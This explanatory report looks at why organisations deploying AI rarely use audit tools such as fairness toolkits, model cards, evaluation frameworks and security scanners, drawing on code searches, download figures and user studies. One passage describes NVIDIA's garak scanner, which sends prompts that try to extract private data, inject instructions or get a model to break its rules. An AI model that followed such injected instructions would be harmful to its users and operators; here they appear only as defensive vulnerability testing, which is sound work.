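# Why organisations that deploy AI leave audit tools unused

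## The tools, the organisations and what "unused" means

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the records and routines around it, against a standard set in advance. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) add in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the check should be systematic, independent and evidence-based. Audit tools are software, templates and frameworks that support such checks by helping to test, scan or document an AI system. Researchers have catalogued 435 of them, and most are free to download. Yet many organisations that deploy AI use none, and proposed explanations range from tight budgets to fear of lawsuits.

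An audit takes more than running a tool. The tool produces a score, a list of warnings or a completed form, and somebody still has to compare that output with a standard and decide what to do about it.

### Builders, sellers and users

Suppose a retailer screens job applicants with software that contains a language model. The model developer is the research lab that trained the model. The vendor is the software company that built a hiring product around the model and sold it. The deployer is the retailer, which uses the product on real applicants.

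A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service, whether it built the system or bought it. This is close to the legal definition in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for private use. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a bank that builds a credit model for its own loan officers is both provider and deployer.

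The bank has far more options for testing than the retailer because it holds the training data and can retrain the model. The retailer may have little more than the CVs it submitted, the scores that came back and a contract.

### Inside and outside audits

An audit is internal when an organisation's own staff carry it out and external when outsiders do. Papers differ on the finer distinctions. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) calls an audit first-party when a company checks its own product; second-party when a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks a supplier; and third-party when an ostensibly independent body does the checking, usually against standards set in advance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators and journalists, and uses "external" for an independent firm on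 contract. A consultancy that a vendor pays to test its product is therefore external under the 2024 definitions, but under those in *Outsider Oversight* the fee may disqualify its work as external oversight. Distinguishing insiders from outsiders is enough for most purposes, with a note of who paid where the money matters.

The most relevant audit for deployers is the one a customer carries out. A retailer that tests a hiring product before signing the contract is auditing another organisation's system. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) classes this as a kind of internal audit if the customer uses inside information. Without that information, the retailer can only test the product as a black box, by submitting applications and recording the outputs.

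### Four families of tool

Most toolmakers have had model builders in mind. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 published tools and found that only 82 came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they worked or were usable. Even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Of those 82, 78% addressed the work of developers and 18% that of organisational leaders. About 60% covered statistical modelling, which a retailer that bought its hiring software does not do, and 23% covered deployment. The review uses "deployer" to mean a job role, held by testers, auditors and system integrators, so its figures for deployers do not describe organisations that buy AI.

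Fairness toolkits are code libraries that measure, and sometimes reduce, differences in how a model treats groups of people. Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are two free examples. The user supplies a list of the model's decisions, a matching list of each person's group and, for some measures, a list of the correct decisions, and the library returns a number. The groups are usually based on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The data scientist has to specify the groups because the software can't determine which ones matter in a given case.

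If the number looks bad, what the organisation can do about it depends on who owns the model. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) groups the available repairs by whether they act on the training data, during training, or on the finished model's outputs. A data scientist at the bank could try all three. The retailer can change only the outputs, and the person who has to act there is probably whoever manages the vendor's contract. That person can move the cut-off score, complain to the vendor or stop using the product.

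Security scanners search code, model files or a running model for known weaknesses or malicious content. They exist partly because a saved model can contain executable code, and with some common file formats, loading the model runs that code. An attacker can therefore plant code in a popular model that steals the passwords of everyone who opens it. Protect AI's *ModelScan* reads a model file byte by byte, without loading it, to look for patterns of unsafe code, and ranks each find from low to critical. A person then has to judge the results. Protect AI advises contacting the model's author immediately, but also using discretion, because data scientists sometimes embed code for innocent reasons.

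NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* tests a running model or a whole application by sending prompts designed to make it fail, such as attempts to extract private data, inject instructions or persuade the model to break its rules. It has more than 190 of these probes and by default collects five responses to each prompt. A detector then checks every response for the relevant failure. The user gets a row of results for each probe, with counts such as 840 acceptable responses out of 840, and a log of the attempts that succeeded. A security engineer can read these results, but fixing the problems is up to whoever controls the application, who might add a filter, limit what the model can access or switch to another model.

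A model card is a short document stating what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists the usual contents for models on the company's public model-sharing site: intended uses and limitations, training details, datasets and evaluation results. The card is a plain text file with a block of machine-readable labels at the top. Writing one takes knowledge that mostly the developer has. The task falls to the model's publisher, who may not do it, because Hugging Face recommends cards but doesn't require them. The intended readers in Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* range from developers and students to policymakers and people whom the model affects, and the company concedes that it is hard to produce one document for all of them. A deployer is usually a reader of the card, not its writer. The card serves its purpose if the person choosing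 a model notices, for example, that its makers never tested it on job applications, and picks another.

Evaluation frameworks run a set of questions or tasks on a model and score the answers. A prominent open one is *Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, develops with Meridian Labs. An Inspect evaluation has three parts: a dataset of questions with ideal answers or grading guidance, a solver that gets the model's response, and a scorer that compares the response with the ideal answer or guidance. The user also needs access to the model, typically through a paid key. Inspect returns scores and a log of each exchange.

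It comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations of abilities such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge, which help a deployer choose between models. They don't test whether a shop's chatbot quotes the right refund policy, so somebody at the shop has to write the questions and correct answers for that. Novices may also miss that when free-form answers need a model as grader, the model under test grades itself unless the user names a different one. Whoever decides which model goes live acts on the scores, and that may well be a product manager who has never opened the log.

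### One number, worked through

Suppose the retailer's hiring model considers 100 men and 100 women, and selects 30 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.21. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

Women passed at 70% of the rate for men. Fairlearn has a one-line function that calculates this ratio by dividing the lowest group's rate by the highest group's. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

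The division is trivial, but to do it the retailer needed a record of whom the model selected and whom it rejected, which may sit on the vendor's servers. It also needed a group label for every applicant, which it has only if it asked and people answered.

The employer also needed to choose a metric. The impact ratio ignores qualifications. Suppose that 60 of the men and 42 of the women were qualified, and that the model picked only qualified people, 30 men and 21 women. It selected half of the qualified applicants in each group, so it treats men and women identically by the equal opportunity measure, which compares selection rates among the qualified only. By the impact ratio it scores 0.70. Both calculations are correct, and although Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* sets out the assumptions behind each measure, choosing between them is a judgement about what the employer owes its applicants.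 Equal opportunity also requires knowing who was qualified, and an employer rarely learns how the people it turned away would have done.

The last requirement is someone who can interpret the results. With only 100 people in each group, a standard statistical test shows that chance alone would produce a gap this wide, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven. Pooled figures can also mislead. Fairlearn's guide gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when men were admitted at a higher overall rate than women. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into, and only four of 85 departments showed a bias against them. A retailer that pools its figures for warehouse and head office hiring could be misled in the same way.

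The software does not determine whether a ratio of 0.70 is a pass or a fail, although a US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats any ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act.

### Five ways of not using a tool

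"Unused" can describe at least five different situations at the retailer:

1. Nobody there knows that fairness toolkits exist.
2. Someone knows, and has never tried one.
3. An analyst tried one, found no group labels in the applicant file and went back to other work.
4. The analyst runs the calculation every quarter and reports the 0.70, and the hiring process carries on as before.
5. The retailer runs the calculation, changes its process in response and publishes nothing.

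The remedies have little in common. Publicity might help a retailer that has never heard of the tools. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, already provides some through the *Inspect* entry in its public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. But a catalogue only helps people who look for tools, and even they may not recognise what they need. Kuehnert and colleagues write that people in organisations are often unsure which tools apply to their own responsibilities. Publicity won't help the analyst whose quarterly figure leads to no action.

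How much of this an investigator can see depends on where she looks. A search of public code will turn up programs that call a fairness toolkit, but it cannot show whether anyone heeded the result, and it misses private code. Interviews are better at revealing tools that were tried and abandoned. The absence of a published audit is the hardest evidence to interpret. It is only weak evidence that nobody ran one, because organisations rarely share internal audit results with outsiders, as Verma and colleagues point out. Even a deployer that truthfully reports using no security scanner may be running a model that somebody else scanned. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the company scans every file in its repositories for malware each time someone commits a change.

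### Five proposed causes

Researchers and practitioners offer five main explanations for non-use. The first is cost, since even a free tool takes staff time and computing, and an outside auditor charges a fee. The second is lack of expertise, where nobody on staff can pick the right tool, run it and interpret the results. The third is fear of liability, the worry that a regulator or plaintiff could later use the record of a problem that a test uncovered. The fourth is unclear pass marks, which leave an organisation with a score but no agreed way to tell whether it is good enough. The fifth is poor fit with daily work, where the tool needs data, access or a step in the process that the people who would run it do not have.

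## What code repositories, downloads and model cards show about use

All five explanations assume that the tools go unused. Programmers leave enough public traces to check part of that assumption: the code they share, the packages they install, the questions they post and the model cards they write. Nearly all of these traces come from people who build models. A retailer that bought its hiring software would probably leave none, even if it tested that software every week.

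### Fairness toolkits in public code

In March 2025, Das and colleagues searched GitHub, the most popular code-sharing site, for lines of Python that import any of 13 fairness toolkits and, separately, for the toolkits' names. They found 1,885 projects, of which 204 remained after filtering.

A program first analysed the structure of each file to check whether the code ever called the toolkit. This removed projects where the import line was only a comment and projects that imported a toolkit without using it. The researchers manually removed unrelated software with the same name. They also excluded real-world projects with a single contributor, which they regarded as private.

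The filtering discarded 1,681 projects, about nine in ten, which shows that a simple search for a toolkit's name greatly overstates use. Even the final 204 include a project that took only a data-conversion function from a toolkit called Fairness Indicators, and that function has no effect on fairness. The discarded projects don't show how many people tried a fairness toolkit and gave up, because some had nothing to do with fairness, others belonged to people working alone, and the account of the filtering gives no count for each reason.

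Of the 204 projects, 144 (71%) were tutorials or other projects for learning about the toolkits. The other 60 dealt with real problems such as credit approval, fraud and police searches. The filter exaggerated this imbalance because it excluded lone developers' real-world projects but kept their tutorials.

The label "real-world" is generous, though, because the researchers assigned it mostly by reading each project's name, description and documentation. Those can show that a problem is real, but not that anyone relied on the model to make decisions. One project that checks a fraud-detection model for bias has "internship" in its name. Another, on the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police, is in a repository called CE888-7-SP, which looks like a university course code.

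Few of the 60 projects used the toolkits for their main purpose. Fifty relied on supporting measures, such as the number of false positives, from which a programmer can build a fairness measure. Only about ten applied a ready-made comparison between groups, such as the impact ratio. Projects that tried to repair a bias were least likely to do so by adjusting the finished model's outputs, the only repair available to an organisation that bought its model.

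The number of projects using a fairness toolkit has grown, but Das and colleagues had no baseline for machine learning as a whole, so the share using one may be flat. In public code, people try these toolkits out far more often than they apply them, which supports this report's premise for fairness toolkits, at least among people who publish their work.

### What users ask, and who answers

The same researchers collected 4,212 posts (989 reports and 3,223 replies) from the public pages where people report problems with the toolkits. They used software to group the posts by vocabulary, then read samples from each group to label it.

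A third of the posts concerned datasets, such as one that triggered an error. A fifth asked for opinions, including on which fairness problems to look for and which measure to choose. Another 12% were about selecting and preparing a model's inputs, such as how to handle several protected attributes at once. Some users couldn't install a toolkit on their operating system. Troubleshooting proper made up about 1%.

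This fits a lack of expertise better than faulty software, since so many of the questions are about what to do. Practitioners have the same trouble choosing a measure when researchers watch them work. But not all the posts are complaints from users, because the toolkits' own developers write there too, and some of the "opinion" threads debate whether to rely on an outside package. The posts also leave out anyone who gave up before posting. Managers who worry about lawsuits are missing too, but they would be unlikely to say so on a public page for bug reports, so the lack of posts about liability is not evidence either way.

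Someone who posts a question about a tool may also get no answer because nobody maintains it any more. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) collected 62 open-source fairness tools, starting with ten from earlier work and adding others through keyword searches on GitHub. They classed a tool as active if anyone had changed its code in the past year. As of 2024, 32% of the tools, or about 20, were active.

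The test is crude, because a finished toolkit may need no changes for a year and a single corrected typo counts as activity. The searches also covered only the top ten results for each keyword, so they probably missed obscure tools, which seem more likely to have been abandoned. Still, Python and its packages keep changing, and a tool that nobody updates will eventually stop working with them.

Of the two best-known toolkits, Fairlearn has been developed more actively than AI Fairness 360. When ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, checked AI Fairness 360 in September 2025, the toolkit had 210 open issues and the latest change to its code was nine months old, recent enough to pass the one-year test. A later ecosyste.ms listing for Fairlearn, *github.com/fairlearn/fairlearn*, shows a release that was five months old.

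Even a well-maintained tool is no use if it was built for another kind of system. Of the 62 tools, 52 handle classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject". Mim and colleagues found ten that support language models or other text processing. A shop that wants to check its chatbot therefore has far fewer tools to choose from than a bank with a credit model.

Kuehnert and colleagues found uncertainty over whose job a tool is meant for, and it is also unclear when to use it. Their review probably understates the problem, because they excluded any tool whose description gave no identifiable user or stage. Among the minority of tools with some evidence of testing, 11% were meant for people who use a model's output in their work. Only two covered the whole life of an AI system, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use: an accountability framework from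 the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft.

The review did not count tests run after publication, so outsiders may have tested some of the other tools since then. Kuehnert and colleagues hypothesise that busy organisations won't look for such studies, which seems plausible for a retailer choosing between two free downloads.

### Are the newer tools more popular?

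Download counts include some private use, because companies install many of the same public packages as everyone else. Most of these Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), an online repository.

Evaluation frameworks for language models are now downloaded far more than fairness toolkits. The most downloaded framework with available figures is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which the research group EleutherAI publishes as lm-eval. It has about 46 times as many downloads as AI Fairness 360, based on listings in two package directories, depscope's *lm-eval* and Cloudsmith's *aif360*. The depscope listing is for a version released in May 2026, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), and the Cloudsmith listing is undated.

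The gap seems to be recent. Around 2024, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, a French government directory, put Fairlearn's figure within 15% of that for DeepEval, a newer framework for testing applications built on language models. Cloudsmith's *lm-eval* listing from 2024 shows the package being downloaded at about a seventh of its 2026 rate. Listings such as ecosyste.ms' *fairness-indicators* and pepy.tech's *infairness* show that smaller fairness toolkits get only two or three thousand downloads a month.

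| Package | Type | Downloads a month | Date | Directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | Evaluation framework | about 1.7 million | May 2026 or later | depscope |
| lm-eval | Evaluation framework | about 230,000 | 2024 | Cloudsmith |
| DeepEval | Evaluation framework | 184,839 | about 2024 | code.gouv.fr |
| Fairlearn | Fairness toolkit | 157,991 | about 2024 | code.gouv.fr |
| AI Fairness 360 | Fairness toolkit | about 36,000 | undated | Cloudsmith |
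| inFairness | Fairness toolkit | 2,635 | 2026 | pepy.tech |
| Fairness Indicators | Fairness toolkit | 2,085 | about April 2025 | ecosyste.ms |

(The figures for lm-eval and AI Fairness 360 are weekly counts converted to months.)

So programmers seem to use the newer tools more, but this doesn't mean that deployers are auditing more. People commonly use lm-eval to score models on standard tests of ability. EleutherAI's 2024 project page, *lm-eval*, reported that dozens of organisations used the tool internally, and those it named, including NVIDIA, Cohere and Mosaic ML, mostly build models.

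### Why downloads mislead in both directions

Many downloads are automatic. Software teams often have a server that reinstalls every package and reruns their tests whenever a programmer submits a change. A team that submits 20 changes each working day could add more than 400 downloads a month. DeepEval's project page advertises that the framework works with any such system. An analyst who runs a fairness toolkit once a quarter might add one download, or none. Download counts therefore overstate the use of evaluation frameworks relative to fairness toolkits.

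Download counts also include packages installed automatically because other packages require them. In spring 2026, PyPI Stats recorded 5.5 million downloads in 30 days for *evaluate*, a Hugging Face package that calculates scores for models. That is more than three times the figure for lm-eval, but lm-eval requires *evaluate*, so some of those downloads came from people who installed lm-eval and may not have known about *evaluate*.

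Some organisations keep a complete copy of PyPI for security or reliability, and their software downloads each new version of every package, according to PyPI Stats. Over one quarter, four outdated versions of inFairness each received between 127 and 177 downloads. This kind of copying may explain the similar counts, since people have little reason to install every old version at nearly the same rate.

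Hugging Face's scoring package, however, averages 278,000 downloads on Wednesdays and 105,000 on Sundays. Much of its use evidently follows the working week rather than a timer, whether people install it themselves or trigger automated builds.

Other errors make the counts too low. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download counts highly inaccurate and lists reasons they can be too high or too low. A company with its own copy of PyPI might download a toolkit once and distribute it to a thousand analysts. Repeat installations on one computer may not be counted either, because the standard installer saves files for reuse.

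Searches of public code miss private work, such as a bank's checks on its credit model, but they occasionally turn up a deployer. The code.gouv.fr listing for Fairlearn includes a template for data science projects, created by France Travail, the French public employment service. The template depends on Fairlearn, so the toolkit is available to anyone who starts a project from it. This doesn't show whether France Travail has tested a live system with Fairlearn.

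### Model cards and the people who write them

Model cards are easier to count because they are public. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the models on Hugging Face as of October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of those without cards were rarely downloaded.

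Many cards left out useful information. A keyword search found a section on training in 74% of cards, but one on limitations in only 17% and one on evaluation in 15%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had cards covering limitations and 47% had cards covering evaluation. Developers who reported results tended to give one score for a whole test set, which can conceal poor performance on a particular group. A retailer choosing a model to screen applicants would want separate scores for each group.

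The environmental impact section was filled in least often, appearing in 639 cards, or 2%. In 542 of those, the text matched a template from software that trains a model and fills in part of its card automatically. Environmental impact and training sections were becoming more common, while the rest were declining. Hardly anyone documented emissions unless the tool they were already using did it for them, which is a small piece of evidence that audit tools go unused because they fit poorly with daily work.

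The more recent *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation results, but only about 65% mentioned safety testing and 60% bias, often superficially. The figure for evaluation results can't be compared with the 2022 figure of 15% to measure progress, because the earlier figure covers every card on the site and relies on keywords to identify sections, whereas the newer study selected 100 cards and judged their content.

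Developers also use different names for the sections of their model cards. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across the cards, including 97 for information about usage. A retailer comparing three models might have to look under three different headings to learn whether their makers intended them for hiring.

The same researchers automated some of that checking with a program that searches the web for a model's public documents and has three language models vote on whether each required item is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Checking 50 models cost less than $3, so cost is hardly a reason for a deployer not to check what a model's developer has disclosed. Developers including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most others scored below 60%, with the largest losses on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. The scores depend on weights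 the researchers chose, and they measure only how much developers disclose, not how good their tests are.

### Does anyone read the cards?

Counting model cards shows what developers write, but not whether deployers read it. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the original proposal for model cards supported the idea with two hypothetical case studies, which can't show what readers do in practice. An experiment by Liang and colleagues in late 2022 comes closest to a field test.

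The researchers picked 42 popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words. Each card took 40 minutes, so writing one need not take long for someone who knows the field, although running any missing tests would add time. The team added 26 cards in one week of November and 16 the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They calculated the effect of a card as the change in downloads for the models that received one, minus the change for the others.

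In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for those without, so the cards had no apparent effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%) and did not change significantly for the comparison models.

The experiment leaves open whether better model cards attract more users. Liang and colleagues point to the small sample, and with only 16 models in the second batch, a few heavy users could have shifted the average. This is a better explanation than their other suggestion, that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the follow-up period for both batches, and the comparison models went through the same holiday.

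Downloads are an imperfect way to judge a model card because people can download a model without reading about its limitations. An effective card can also reduce downloads by helping readers see that a model is unsuitable for them.

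## What happens when practitioners try the tools

Code searches and download counts show that people try audit tools, but not how well they manage to use them. To find out, several research teams have given practitioners a set task and watched them work. Most participants were data scientists and engineers. Some worked for organisations that deploy AI, including a retailer and a public body, but the tasks put participants in the position of the bank that builds its own credit model. None had to test a product bought from a vendor.

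### The tutoring task

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest account of practitioners trying the tools. The researchers looked for people who had run into fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Forty-one people answered the invitation, 12 came to an interview and 11 finished. They averaged five years of programming experience and three of machine learning.

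Participants worked with data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools, including their grades, sex, address and parents' jobs. They had to predict how well pupils would do, so that teachers could decide which ones should get tutoring. Each participant first spent 30 to 60 minutes alone, exploring the data and training a model. In the interview they looked through two toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, for about half an hour, then chose one and tried to use it to find and reduce unfairness in their model. They said what they were thinking as they went.

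Deng and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 completed at least one section and only 21 finished it, so some of the results come from about two dozen people. The researchers advertised it partly in online groups about fairness in machine learning, whose members probably care about the subject more than most.

### Changing the problem to suit the tool

Seven participants set up the tutoring task as a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number, such as a pupil's final grade. Both toolkits offer better support for classification, which here means labelling each pupil "needs tutoring" or "doesn't need tutoring". Five of the seven switched to classification when they realised this. One said switching made Fairlearn's example easier to follow. Only two people in the whole study objected to letting the tool determine the kind of model.

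Replacing predicted grades with a yes-or-no label hides how far behind each pupil is. A teacher with ten tutoring places can use predicted grades to pick the ten pupils who are furthest behind, but a yes-or-no label puts a pupil just below the cut-off in the same category as one who is failing everything. Somebody also has to choose the cut-off, and that choice can change the fairness results.

The five volunteers could easily change the model because nobody was using it yet. One survey respondent reported that AI Fairness 360 was hard to apply to their organisation's many models that didn't give yes-or-no answers. An organisation is unlikely to rebuild a working model to suit a free tool, so the same mismatch that led the volunteers to change the problem could easily lead an employer not to use the tool.

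### Why deleting sex doesn't make a model fair

Nine of the 11 participants regarded sex as a sensitive feature, meaning one that could lead to unfair treatment. Seven of them removed or ignored sensitive features. None of the seven considered whether the remaining data contained proxies, which are features that carry much of the same information as the one removed.

Suppose a vendor trains a hiring model on the past decisions of managers who favoured men. The vendor deletes the applicants' sex but keeps a column showing who has taken a career break. Most applicants who have taken one are women, so the managers turned those applicants down more often, and the model learns to reject them.

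Now 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer. Ten of the men and 40 of the women have taken a break, and the model rejects them all. It selects half of everyone else, which is 45 of the remaining 90 men and 30 of the remaining 60 women. The selection rates are 0.45 and 0.30, and the impact ratio is:

0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67

Women pass at two-thirds the rate of men, although the model has no record of anyone's sex. If the retailer has also deleted that information, its analyst can't calculate the ratio. The usual solution is to leave sex out of the model's inputs but keep it in a separate file for testing.

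The seven participants were being reasonable. Deleting sex prevents a model from applying one rule to men and another to women, so a man and a woman with identical CVs would get the same result from the model in the example. But it doesn't remove the effects of the managers' earlier decisions.

*A Framework for Fairness* (Richardson and Gilbert, 2021) describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London introduced in the 1980s to do the first screening of its applicants. The program's results matched those of human selectors 90% to 95% of the time. When staff raised concerns, the school's review board treated this agreement as evidence against bias, although it could also mean that the program shared the selectors' biases. The UK's racial equality commission later found that the program was marking applicants down for their names and places of birth.

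Leaving out a sensitive feature can also give people false reassurance. In an experiment that Richardson and Gilbert review, users' trust in a model rose almost tenfold when researchers produced explanations that omitted the features users would have found objectionable. A manager who hears from a vendor that its product "doesn't use sex or race" could make the same mistake.

### Copying the example

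Most of Deng and colleagues' participants copied code directly from the toolkits' tutorials. Programmers often do this with new packages, and they usually notice mistakes because the program crashes. But a fairness tutorial also contains choices, such as which groups to compare and which measure to use, and the copied code will still run when those choices are wrong for the task. Only one participant, a data scientist in retail who had studied sociology, tried to think through what those choices implied.

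The participants struggled mainly because they didn't know enough to choose a suitable comparison. An analyst in that position with nobody to ask can finish the calculation without knowing whether it was the right one. Programming was less of a problem. The participants had never used either toolkit, but they got as far as writing code with one of them in a single session. Some recognised that they needed help choosing a comparison, and several wanted to talk to experts on education or the law, in one case before even building a model. In the survey, 21 of 27 respondents said they would involve legal and regulatory experts in a fairness problem.

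Lack of expertise can lead to a bad audit rather than no audit, because someone who doesn't realise that a copied measure is unsuitable has no reason to stop using it. It probably does deter other people from using the tools at all. Richardson and Gilbert found that practitioners in several studies felt overwhelmed by toolkits and checklists, and some thought they weren't qualified to use them. Such people seem less likely to volunteer for a study that observes them trying the tools.

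Ten of the 11 participants said their workplace would adopt a toolkit only if it fit easily into their existing work. Eight noticed that Fairlearn's commands resemble those of scikit-learn, the popular Python library they already used to build models. This resemblance may be one reason people seem to download Fairlearn more than AI Fairness 360. Six participants also liked a Fairlearn dashboard that charted the results, and some thought it would help them persuade managers, but Fairlearn's team had stopped developing the dashboard by the time the study came out.

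### Volunteers without a boss

Deng and colleagues gave their participants a tool, a dataset and time to use them, all of which a retailer's analyst might lack. The pupils' records included sex, but Richardson and Gilbert point out that many practitioners have no access to sensitive attributes, and one of the trial's participants remarked that datasets in Sweden rarely include race. The participants also didn't have to worry that a bad result would end up in court. The trial is therefore weak evidence on cost and fear of liability, but much better evidence on expertise and on how well the tools fit the problems people bring to them.

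The error rates are harder to generalise. Three-quarters of the people who answered the invitation dropped out or never took part, and those who stayed were probably keener than the average analyst, who might make more mistakes. But everyone was using the toolkits for the first time and had little time to learn them. With a month to practise, they might have stopped relying on the tutorials.

The time pressure was only partly a product of the study, though. When asked, participants said they would look for a quick solution at work too, and 14 of 24 survey respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest one available. Other answers suggested that practitioners often lack time and authority at work. Only five of 31 respondents said that their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. The researchers supplied the demand for fairness testing in the trial, but 22 of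 24 respondents said that demand from stakeholders, such as managers or customers, was important in deciding whether to test at all.

### Do toolkits widen or narrow what people look for?

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners to find out whether toolkits make people think about fairness for the first time, and whether they encourage people to think about nothing else. Twenty already knew either Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. All 30 considered how a hospital might predict which patients would need readmission within 30 days. The ten without experience then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and tackled a similar problem, predicting for an insurance company who would make heavy use of medical services.

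Before the tutorial, the ten novices didn't think on their own about whether their models would treat groups differently. Afterwards, they discussed unfair results, compared measures and suggested fixes. But Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group that did both tasks without a tutorial, so practice or the interviewers' questions could explain some of the change. One participant said the discussion as a whole had changed their view more than the toolkit had.

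The novices considered a wider range of issues, but only within the toolkit's own subject. The researchers found no sign that toolkits affected how much people thought about harms that fairness measures don't cover, such as invasions of privacy or the use of a model for a purpose that is wrong in itself. The insurer can use a toolkit to compare its error rates for men and women, but not to settle whether it should charge people more because a model expects them to be ill.

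Of the 30 practitioners, 12 used the fairness toolkits uncritically. They either ran every available measure without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once some arbitrarily chosen measures reached a certain value. These 12 included six of the ten people with no experience of fairness work, four of the nine with some and two of the 11 with a lot. The groups are small, and people who stay in the field may be more careful to begin with, but this comparison is better evidence for the value of expertise than a trial that includes only first-time users.

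About half of the more experienced practitioners worried that toolkits could limit critical thinking. One said that for many companies, fairness is "just a small checkbox". The interviews partly support this worry. They show that people trusted the measures too readily, but not that toolkits made anyone forget about other harms.

Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fairness in Practice*, found that toolkits strongly influenced the decisions of 20 practitioners in a simulated scenario. According to Deng and colleagues, Richardson's team had selected the toolkits' results for participants to review. The study is therefore less useful for learning how people run a toolkit, but more relevant to a manager who reads a report prepared by an analyst. If the report sways the manager, and the analyst copied its measure from a tutorial, the tutorial's writer may have influenced the decision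 more than the manager or the analyst realises.

Users may also believe a toolkit has run checks that it hasn't. In one study Richardson and Gilbert review, participants had to pick a toolkit's functions from a list, and most grossly overestimated what it could do.

### An experiment with documentation

A datasheet describes who collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for, much as a model card describes a model. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. She gave a datasheet to 11 of 23 participants, chosen at random, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the document from differences between participants.

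The participants had to plan a system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour on camera. They received 171 photographs of faces, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white, so a system trained on them might work less well for women and people who aren't white. The datasheet stated that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source, and that the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to their use. It didn't mention other problems Boyd had built into the task, such as shoppers' privacy.

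Participants had about 25 minutes to explore the material while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, asking directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

| First mentioned an ethical issue | With datasheet (11 people) | Without datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
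| Never | 1 | 0 |

The result favours datasheets, but with so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as seven to four, in either direction, more than one time in five. An effect is more believable because four of the seven first raised an issue while reading the datasheet, and the only person in the datasheet group who never mentioned one was also the only one who didn't read it.

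One engineer joked through most of the datasheet that its contents didn't matter for the task, but started to feel uncomfortable on reading that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them. Another took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had probably discussed the concerns already. This participant still read it critically, but a hurried buyer might feel reassured and read no further.

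Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least some of it, which suggests that engineers will read documentation if they are given it and have time to read it. A deployer comparing models on a public site has to find the documents first, and they may disclose much less than Boyd's datasheet, since most model cards have no section on limitations.

### Would better design or training help?

Some of the errors look like design problems. In *Fairkit-learn*, Johnson, Bartola and colleagues tested a toolkit they had built to help people compare models on both fairness and quality. They had 54 students use it, scikit-learn and AI Fairness 360. The models students produced with the new toolkit balanced fairness and quality better than those produced with the other two. The paper reports that users can select models up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those they would be likely to train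 with scikit-learn.

This is encouraging, but 67% is a maximum, and scikit-learn is a general-purpose library that isn't designed to measure fairness. Comparing the new toolkit with AI Fairness 360 is a harder test. The participants were students, and the toolkit's makers ran the study.

Toolmakers sometimes test their tools on even fewer people. *Visual Auditor* (2022), which displays the groups of people for whom a model works badly, was tried by four data scientists and engineers. All four were interested in using it again, but they were experts who rated their knowledge of machine learning at the highest level available. Their interest is therefore little evidence that a retailer's analyst could use the tool.

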